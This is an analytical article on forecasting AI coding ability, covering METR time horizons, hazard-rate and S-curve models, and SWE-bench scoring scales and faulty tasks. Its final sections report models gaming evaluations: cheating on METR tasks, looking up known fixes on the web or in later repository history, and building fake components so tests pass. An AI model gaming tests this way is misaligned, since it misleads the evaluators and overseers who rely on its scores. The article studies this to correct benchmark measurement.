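If the 50% horizon is h, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of h and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by ten. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does. The 99% horizon reaches it about four years after the 50% horizon, and each further nine adds about two more years.

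Ord noticed that people did not fit this pattern. METR's contractors had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts at 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded in more than 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at recovering from mistakes. Another is that the contractors differed in ability, so the average combines several half-lives.

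In January 2026, Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which is often used in medical survival studies and allows the risk of failure to change during a task. The chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the scale and k the shape. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, it was about 0.37.

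This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that AI agents probably do not have a constant half-life after all. Ord put the typical k for AI at about 0.6. The table shows how this affects a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon if the failure rate is constant (k = 1) | Horizon if it falls during the task (k = 0.6) |
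|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

These figures are very uncertain at high success rates. The Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, but its 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long, according to Ord. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates as low as 0.01% could take more than 10,000 tasks.

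The spacing of milestones depends less on the value of k than on whether it changes. If an AI's failure rate halves at every point in a task, its 50% horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 2 when k is 1 and about 3.2 when k is 0.6. As long as k stays constant, this factor is the same for each halving, so if the halvings come at regular intervals, the horizon also doubles at regular intervals. Hamilton found no link between k and model size, and Ord notes that k has changed little as models have improved. If k moved closer to its value for people in later models, the 50% and 80% horizons would no longer grow at the same rate.

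### Why time-horizon curves cannot settle the question

Averaging over many tasks can make the failure rate seem to fall during a task even when it is constant within each one. Suppose an AI has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and eight hours on the others. It succeeds on 38% of 4-hour tasks and 25% of 8-hour tasks. If its failure rate were the same on every task, it would succeed on only about 15% of the 8-hour tasks. The actual rate is higher because most of its successes come from the easier group. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

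Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. If tasks can differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 shows only that the k within each task is at least 0.6. The failure rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising, and no amount of data of the same kind would distinguish these cases.

Running the same task several times shows whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For some leading models, the results suggested that it rises. But this interpretation assumes that the first half-hour of a long task is as hard as a task that takes half an hour in total.

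Zhao tested that assumption on chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous answer. The 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. In a pilot with the model Qwen3-8B, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to 48. Three more experiments, one with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gave the same result. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

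If the early steps of a long coding task are harder in the same way, the horizon will be shorter than the per-step error rate on short tasks implies. The intervals between milestones would stay equal only if this effect grew regularly with task length. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether a run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, not only at the end, and give models the same task at two lengths.

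### The march of nines

A different argument for a steady pace comes from self-driving cars. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, reaching 99% adds the second, and reaching 99.9% adds the third. Karpathy said that "every single nine is the same amount of work."

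Karpathy guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in those five years. In about 2014, a Waymo car gave him a faultless ride around Palo Alto, and self-driving seemed close, but in 2025 he still considered it far from finished. The comparison extends to production software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, but not to casual programming, where errors do little harm.

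Patel objected that much of the time spent developing self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense, which language models already provide. Karpathy was not sure how much of this they provide, since they still make many mistakes. He added that software engineering covers a much wider range of situations than driving.

Steps that require equal work can take different amounts of time if the pace of work changes. Suppose each nine takes one unit of work, and developers have just reached the first. If they do half a unit a year, every further nine takes two years, which is roughly what Karpathy described at Tesla. But if the total work done so far doubles every year, it reaches two units, enough for the second nine, after 1 year. The third nine then takes another 0.58 years and the fourth another 0.42.

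Under a power law with α at 0.5, each nine takes 100 times as much computing power as the last, rather than the same amount. If computing power quadruples every year, each nine takes 3.3 years. Fogelson and colleagues connect Karpathy's phrase to the power law because the number of nines rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. On this account, the intervals are equal only if effort keeps growing exponentially, whereas Karpathy's account, taken literally, requires developers to do the same amount of work each year.

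### When the intervals are level

The effect of growing effort therefore depends on how the cost of milestones changes.

| Cost of each further milestone | Same amount of work each year | Total work grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount of work | Level intervals | Shrinking intervals |
| Enough work to multiply the total so far by a fixed factor | Lengthening intervals | Level intervals |

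For coding, the more plausible reason to expect roughly equal intervals is that each step takes more effort than the last, but effort is growing exponentially. Companies have been increasing their effort, and the power laws suggest that each halving of the error rate requires multiplying computing power by a fixed factor. The argument also depends on the success curve keeping its shape as horizons grow, and on algorithms and training methods continuing to improve at a steady rate.

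Exponential growth in computing power is the assumption most likely to fail within a few years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon, so each doubling takes twice as long. They applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which its computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. The forecast for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability then moves from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Kwa and colleagues also expect limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat, but think companies will partly make up for this by investing more in better algorithms.

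Whitfill and colleagues' forecast treats computing power rather than labour as the limit on research, so it leaves out any speed-up from AI doing AI research. Such a speed-up could shorten the intervals even under a power law. Without it, Sourbut expects growth in computing power to slow to about fourfold a year and eventually to about 1.5-fold, the pace at which hardware improves. Under an unchanged power law, the slowdown from fourfold to 1.5-fold would make each doubling of the horizon take 3.4 times as long.

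## The case that the last steps will take longest

Some forecasters expect coding ability to follow an S-shaped curve, like the total number of cases in an epidemic. Cases double at regular intervals while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, then each doubling takes longer as fewer people remain to infect. If they are right, the steady doublings since 2019 belong to the early part of the curve, and the last milestones before expert level will take longest.

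### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

The usual S-curve is the logistic, the same shape that METR fits to each AI's success rate. Here it describes how the best time horizon h changes with the date t:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−s(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling and s sets the speed. The curve is steepest at the inflection point t₀, the date when h reaches half of K. Long before t₀, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so h is close to K·e^(s(t − t₀)), which grows exponentially with a doubling time of ln 2/s.

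Later doublings take longer. Going from a horizon of x to 2x takes

(ln 2/s) × [1 + log₂((K − x)/(K − 2x))]

The logarithm in the bracket is almost zero while x is a small fraction of K, and it grows without limit as 2x approaches K. The table uses an invented ceiling of 100 hours and an early doubling time of 131 days.

| Doubling of the horizon | Days | Interval ratio r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours | 133 | – |
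| 2 to 4 hours | 135 | 1.01 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 139 | 1.03 |
| 8 to 16 hours | 148 | 1.07 |
| 16 to 32 hours | 171 | 1.15 |
| 32 to 64 hours | 251 | 1.47 |
| 64 to 128 hours | never | – |

The first four doublings take a year and a half, and the fourth takes only 15 days longer than the first, a difference that small errors in the dates would hide. A forecaster who had seen only those four would reasonably conclude that r is about 1 and expect the horizon to pass 100 hours about a year later, but it never does.

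The inflection point comes late in this sequence, at 50 hours. By then, each doubling has been taking longer than the one before for more than two years, and the horizon will never double again.

### A slowdown dated to June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. They used METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had earlier fitted an S-curve to older data and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the newer data and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025.

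The fitted curve implies a ceiling below four hours, though they do not emphasise how low this is. The ceiling is twice the horizon at the inflection point. Grok 4 came out a month after that point, and METR gave it a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

Their second model splits ability into two parts that multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

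Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. "Base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it to think through a problem before answering. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

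The product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because one technology can still be improving quickly as another levels off. Suppose three technologies contribute equally to the growth rate and the horizon doubles every 4 months. Once one has levelled off, a doubling takes 6 months, and once two have, it takes 12. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. A new breakthrough would add another factor and restore the pace. Their model assumes that none arrives, and they leave it to people who know the technology better to judge whether to expect one.

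The S-curves fit the data well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted that curve to the horizon itself, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. When error is measured on the horizon itself, a five-minute error counts the same for every model, though it is small for a model with a two-hour horizon and 150 times GPT-2's entire horizon. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how closely each curve matches the latest models, and very little on the first few years. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. *Position*, a version of the paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, keeps the 2025 inflection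 point but has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

New measurements soon contradicted the single S-curve. METR had published a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but that model was not among the preprint's 15. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Part of the jump comes from METR's larger task suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same proportion would put it at no more than about six hours, half the estimate for Opus 4.6.

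The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast doesn't separate from METR's exponential until July 2026. Newsroom America reported in November that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in METR's updated plot. By then the two forecasts had differed for only about four months, enough time for one doubling at the recent pace.

Measurement has also become less reliable at the top of the range, where any plateau would appear. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust, but even the lowest is well above the single S-curve's ceiling.

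### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because it has seen no evidence that growth is slowing. It also has only the left side of the curve, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

A small example shows how large this effect is. Suppose three measurements at equal intervals give horizons of 1 hour, 2 hours and y hours. Exactly one logistic curve passes through all three points, and its ceiling is

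K = 4 / (4 − y)

The ceiling is 20 hours if y is 3.8 hours, 40 if y is 3.9, and 80 if y is 3.95. If y is exactly 4 hours, growth is exponential and has no ceiling, and if y is higher, growth is faster than exponential. A 5% error in one measurement is therefore enough to change the forecast from endless exponential growth to a plateau at 20 hours, and METR's uncertainty about a single model is often a factor of two.

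This sensitivity also makes it hard to rule out a nearby ceiling. Steady doublings up to 4 hours are almost equally consistent with a limit at 80 hours and with no limit. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data, but they describe it as entirely empirical. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not force the trend to be exponential, but it also gives no reason for the trend to continue.

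Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but argues that forecasters are bad at guessing when. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters have repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to stall. The essay recommends Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend. Under this rule, a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. In the version the essay uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of t/(T + t) of ending within the next t years. Counting from 2019, T is seven years, and the chance of the trend ending within two years is 22%.

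The seven doublings from a 16-hour horizon to a working year would take 2.5 years if each took 131 days. Lindy's law gives about a one-in-four chance that the trend changes before then, or nearly one in two if the trend is dated from the start of 2024, when horizons began to grow faster. These odds include the chance that progress speeds up. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is more likely than they imply needs to explain what would cause it.

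### Curves that levelled off below 80%

Forecasters are tempted to fit S-curves to benchmark scores because no score can exceed 100%. In 2025, one forecaster fitted two kinds of S-curve, logistic and cumulative normal, to scores on four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, to estimate how many tasks AI would never solve. All the curves levelled off below 80%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified that August was about 75%, according to a reply to tdo. This was just below the predicted ceiling for that benchmark, which models have since passed.

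The forecaster had doubted the low ceilings, which implied that a fifth or more of the tasks were faulty. Benchmarks do contain some faulty tasks, but that seemed far too many, and a recent slowdown in scores seemed a likelier explanation. The failure is therefore good evidence against treating a fitted curve's ceiling as a permanent limit, but much weaker evidence about how long the remaining intervals will be. Going from 75% to 80% removes only a fifth of the errors, and scores could keep rising while each halving of the error rate takes longer than the last.

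Scores can also flatten when ability grows at a steady rate. The same forecaster noted that task lengths on SWE-bench Verified seem to follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the median task takes an hour, the standard deviation is two doublings, and an AI solves every task shorter than its horizon, which doubles at regular intervals. As the horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the score goes from 50% to 69%, 84%, 93% and 98%. The gain per doubling shrinks from 19 points to about 4.

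This suggests a better test for a slowdown. At a steady pace the score curve is symmetrical, so going from 50% to 98% takes as long as going from 2% to 50%. If the upper half takes longer, progress has slowed or the hardest tasks are unusually hard. The forecaster expected any one benchmark to provide only weak evidence and suggested combining several.

### The limit on reinforcement learning

The way companies achieved the recent gains is a more specific reason to expect longer intervals. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks, and developers use it to teach models to reason before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, including METR's time horizon, and linked the acceleration to reasoning models.

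While reinforcement learning uses only a small share of a company's computing power, the company can increase that amount much faster than the total by taking computing power from other uses. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows 16-fold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share rises to 4% after one year, 16% after two and 64% after three. The share cannot quadruple again, so reinforcement learning compute can then grow little faster than the total. If the horizon rises as a power of reinforcement learning compute, a drop from 16-fold to fourfold growth doubles the horizon's doubling time. Unlike the slowdown in compute growth that Whitfill and colleagues modelled, this slowdown would happen even if the total kept growing at the same rate.

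A forecast from early 2026 put the recent doubling time for horizons at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year, and predicted that progress would slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. The gains already made would remain. Two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times as long as they would have been at the old rate, equivalent to roughly two extra years of progress at that rate. The forecast was a best guess and included the possibility that AI's help with research would speed progress up instead.

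Earlier results had suggested that scaling up reinforcement learning brings only moderate gains. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought it plausible that much larger training runs would bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. If scaling up sped up progress only moderately, progress should slow only moderately when scaling reaches its limit.

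So far, the evidence from 2026 points away from a slowdown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

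That comparison period includes much of the growth in reinforcement learning, so the pace has risen from a level that was already unsustainable according to the forecast. The pace would probably not have fallen even without AI's help with research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI, and calculate that AI's help made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Dividing the twofold pace by 1.7 leaves about 1.2 times the pace of the comparison period. These figures are rough and come from one company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

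A shortage of computing power could still limit progress later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up without such a shortage rules out the view that shortages limit progress early and strongly. But Davidson had always found it more plausible that they would do so later, and the new evidence does not exclude this. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case more research on the same computers would achieve less.

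### The tasks that are left

The last milestones could also take longest because AI learns the easiest tasks first. Suppose a program can check the answers to 80% of a benchmark's tasks, and AI's error rate on these halves every six months. The other 20% depend on judgement, and the error rate on those halves every two years. AI initially fails half the tasks of each kind.

| Overall error rate | Months taken |
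|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 7 |
| 25% to 12.5% | 9 |
| 12.5% to 6.3% | 11 |
| 6.3% to 3.1% | 16 |
| 3.1% to 1.6% | 21 |

The last interval is almost three times as long as the first, even though progress does not slow on either kind of task. Most of the early gains come from the checkable tasks, and nearly all the errors left at the end are on tasks that need judgement.

Some evidence supports this division. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, which is easy when tests can run the code and hard when the task is to choose a research direction. Newsroom America describes two of METR's new tasks where success is hard to judge. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AI is behind on such tasks, but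 a single round of testing cannot show whether it is also improving more slowly on them, as the argument requires.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers evidence on the rate of improvement. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can mark, and Naam argues that this selects against the messiness of real work. On OpenAI's own internal work, the length of tasks that its models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is a short record. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would hold the measured length down however much the models improved.

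The division may not last either. The table is based on developers continuing to work on both kinds of task at the same rate, but they have more reason to work on judgement once it accounts for most of the remaining errors. If that cut the time each improvement on those tasks takes from two years to one, the later intervals would approach 12 months instead of 24, but would still be longer than the first.

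## How the choice of scale can make progress look faster or slower

Milestones can seem to be coming faster or more slowly on the same test scores, depending on the scale used to compare them. SWE-bench is a good example because AI systems went from solving almost none of its tasks to solving most of them in just over two years.

### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 code changes that developers had proposed for 12 popular Python projects. They kept a change if developers had accepted it, it resolved a reported problem, and it made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. In each, an AI receives the problem report and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to edit the code to solve the problem. A program then runs tests that the AI has not seen, some to check that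 the problem is gone and others to check that everything else still works. Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that the project's maintainers would accept the change.

Some of the tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one in which a user reports that a program ignores one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the AI's code must produce a warning in the exact words that the program's developers settled on later, in a discussion the AI cannot see. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three checking each one, and removed the 68.3% that at least one reviewer considered seriously flawed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks, and the reviewers thought that fewer than 10% of these would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

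### Three scales and two answers

In October 2023, the best score on the full SWE-bench benchmark was 1.96%, by Anthropic's Claude 2. About 12 months later, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). About 13 months after that, in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% on Verified, as ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the same figure for the best score at that time.

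| Scale | First span | Second span | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 47 | 32 | Slower |
| Halvings of the error rate | 0.94 | 1.42 | Faster |
| Log-odds gained | 3.9 | 1.5 | Slower |

The error rate fell from 98.04% to 51% and then to 19.1%. The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two error rates, so the first drop was log₂(98.04/51), or 0.94 halvings. The log-odds of success rose from −3.91 to −0.04 and then to 1.44.

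Each halving took an average of 12.7 months in the first span and 9.2 in the second, an interval ratio of about 0.7. On the log-odds scale, each unit took 3.1 months and then 8.8, a ratio of about 2.8. A forecaster who extended these patterns would expect progress to accelerate rapidly on the halving scale and slow severely on the log-odds scale.

The scales give different results because they weight the first successes differently. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the number of tasks solved but removes only one failure in 49, so the error rate barely falls. Log-odds reflect both changes. In the first span, the success rate rose 25-fold and the error rate fell by a factor of 1.9. The natural logarithms of these numbers, 3.2 and 0.7, add up to the gain of 3.9 in log-odds. In the second span, the success rate rose by a factor of only 1.7, while the error rate fell by a factor of 2.7.

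### Differences between the tests

The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table, because the first score comes from the full benchmark and the other two from Verified, an easier subset. OpenAI found that GPT-4o solved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified. If Claude 2 had also scored twice as high on Verified, at about 4%, the first span's gains would have been 45 points, 0.91 halvings and 3.1 units of log-odds. The second span would still look slower on two scales and faster on the third.

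A change in the scaffold, the software around the models, probably matters more. Claude 2 could not run code, and it wrote its edit using only the files that a keyword search returned. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and the model could keep testing and revising, sometimes for more than 100 turns.

In OpenAI's figures for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold like Claude 2's and 28.3% with a better one. The better scaffold added about 2.7 units of log-odds, a gain more than two-thirds as large as the first span's total. Claude 2 might have gained less from better tools. But if models could make the jump from no tools to good tools only once, much of the apparent slowdown on the log-odds scale reflects the end of that jump rather than slower progress in the models.

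The middle score is itself uncertain. A Princeton leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 38%, while Anthropic reported 49%. With 38% in the middle, the gains become 36 points and then 43, so progress speeds up on the percentage-point scale as well. Anthropic's figure is the better match for its own later score of 80.9%, but running the same model in a different way changes the score enough to reverse the result.

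### What would justify a scale

Any scale that rises with the score ranks the systems in the same order, so the ranking cannot show which scale is right. A forecaster could even make the two spans equal by counting each halving of the error rate as equal to about eight doublings of the success rate. Nobody has a reason to use that scale, but the scores alone do not rule it out. Forecasters have to justify their choice of scale by the purpose of the forecast or by a theory of how AI improves.

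Measuring progress in percentage points suits a company with a fixed backlog of similar tasks, because each extra task solved saves about the same amount. Counting halvings of the error rate makes more sense if people have to find and repair each failure, since going from 10% to 5% halves their work. It also suits the theory that errors fall as a power law in computing power, which predicts equal intervals only on this scale.

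Log-odds fit METR's way of measuring time horizons. Under its curve, each doubling of the horizon adds β × ln 2 to the log-odds of success on a task of a given length, or about 0.6 if β is 0.86. The first span would then equal 6.5 doublings and the second 2.5. METR's doubling time of 131 days implies about three doublings in each, so the second span roughly matches its measurements and the first is far too large. This check is rough, because Verified mixes tasks of different lengths and β comes from METR's tasks, but it supports the view that better tools and an easier test inflated the first span.

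TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) noted that the vertical axis of Anthropic's announcement chart did not start at zero, which exaggerated the model's lead. Opus 4.5 scored 3 percentage points higher than its nearest rival, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which scored 77.9%. That is about 14% fewer failures.

### Milestones chosen afterwards

After choosing a scale, a forecaster still has to decide where to put the milestones. If an AI's error rate halves exactly every 12 months, three sets of round-number milestones give three different patterns in the time between milestones.

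| Error-rate milestones | Months between them | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 30%, 15%, 10% | 17, 12, 7 | Intervals shrink |
| 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% | 12, 12, 12 | Intervals stay level |
| 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 9, 12, 19 | Intervals lengthen |

The patterns in the first and third rows come entirely from the size of the steps. Equal steps on a scale chosen in advance avoid this problem.

When milestones are set at round numbers, their dates also depend partly on chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%, five tasks short of half, so it would set the date for a 48% milestone, but a later model would set the date for a 50% one. On a test of 500 tasks, chance alone produces an error of about two percentage points in a score near 50%.

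The choice of where to end the series can matter just as much. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, whose full title ends "then the climb got hard", lists Claude scores that rose from 72.7% to 81.42% over nine months. That is 0.56 halvings of the error rate. The last score is for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. According to Codesota, Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% in April, another 0.58 halvings in about two months. A forecaster whose data ended in February would have reported a slowdown that was gone by April.

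### Tasks that no correct solution can pass

OpenAI had noticed the same slow progress in February, when the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had already estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve, checked 40 of them by hand and judged 14 faulty. If the other 45 were faulty at the same rate, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. The estimate rose to 10% when they assumed the same rate among tasks that only one or two systems had solved.

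OpenAI's audit found more faults. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks (about 82, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark). In one, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

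If a share f of the tasks is faulty and rejects every correct solution, an AI that solves all the other tasks still has a measured error rate of f. An AI with a measured error rate of e has an error rate of (e − f)/(1 − f) on the valid tasks. The table uses this formula to recalculate the halvings, with the same f for all three scores.

| Faulty tasks | Halvings in the first span | Halvings in the second span |
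|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 1.42 |
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.71 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.17 |
| 16.4% | 1.24 | 3.68 |

The full benchmark had many more faulty tasks than Verified, but this hardly affects the first span because Claude 2 failed almost all the valid tasks too. If half of the full set were faulty, the 1.10 in the third row would fall to 1.08.

Removing the floor makes the acceleration on the error scale stronger, but the size of that acceleration depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of f, the share of faulty tasks. The error and log-odds scales still disagree. Even if 16.4% of tasks are faulty, progress slows on the log-odds scale, from a gain of 4.1 to a gain of 3.1.

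The floor also makes later intervals look longer, as any permanent errors would. With 10% of tasks faulty, halving Opus 4.5's errors on valid tasks twice would reduce its measured error rate only from 19.1% to 12.3%.

Even so, scores have kept rising. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* lists a top score of 93.9%, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which means about 30 failures in 500 tasks. If 50 tasks are faulty, the model passed at least 20 of them, or more than 50 if 82 are faulty. It could have guessed some of the unstated requirements or already known the answers.

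### Answers that models remember or look up

Verified's tasks and solutions are public, and developers train models on public code, so models may have seen the answers in training. This is called contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, and each could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash repeated one fix down to the line numbers when given little more than the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the task did not, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

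Contamination distorts the intervals between milestones if it affects later models more than earlier ones. Jimenez and colleagues found that most models in 2023 did about as well on tasks from that year as on older ones, so memorization probably helped little then. Some of the gains since may therefore come from memorization, but nobody has measured how much.

Models can also find answers during the test. The clearest evidence comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved these tasks. Jain works at Cursor, which makes coding tools and has a rival benchmark. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successes. The model usually found the fix on the web, but sometimes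 it searched the project's stored history, which included changes made after the problem was reported.

When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Newer models exploit these routes more, so the exploits inflate measured progress as well as individual scores. Cursor also tested both Claude models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark.

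| Test conditions | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Halvings of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and later history available | 76.3% | 91.2% | 1.42 |
| Both blocked | 76.1% | 82.0% | 0.41 |

More than two-thirds of the apparent halvings disappear when the model can't look up the answers. Blocking the web may also remove legitimate help, and how often the model uses exploits depends on its instructions. Even so, anyone who dated milestones from the test with web access would have put them much too close together.

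Other developers have run into the same problem. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a model at the AI company Poolside whose SWE-Bench Pro score rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, because it had found the project's later history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a model that found the later history for a SWE-Bench Verified task and copied the fix. Blocking these routes can lead models to try others. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests for a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, some models that could not download a missing software component made a fake one. The fake passed on the machine where the model had worked but failed on a clean copy.

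### Where the benchmarks stand late in 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but not all other companies followed. Steel, which collects published scores, lists results from that month or later for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.6%) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 (80.2%). Anthropic included Verified in a technical report in early 2026, but its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* opens with other tests. Two independent evaluators have also treated the benchmark differently. Vals AI has archived it, while Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* but still publishes results, with the web blocked and later history removed. Researchers also still use it, for example in the November 2026 paper *Maco-RL*.

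In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The error rate halved about every four months, less than half the time a halving took on Verified. But OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark within five months of making it.

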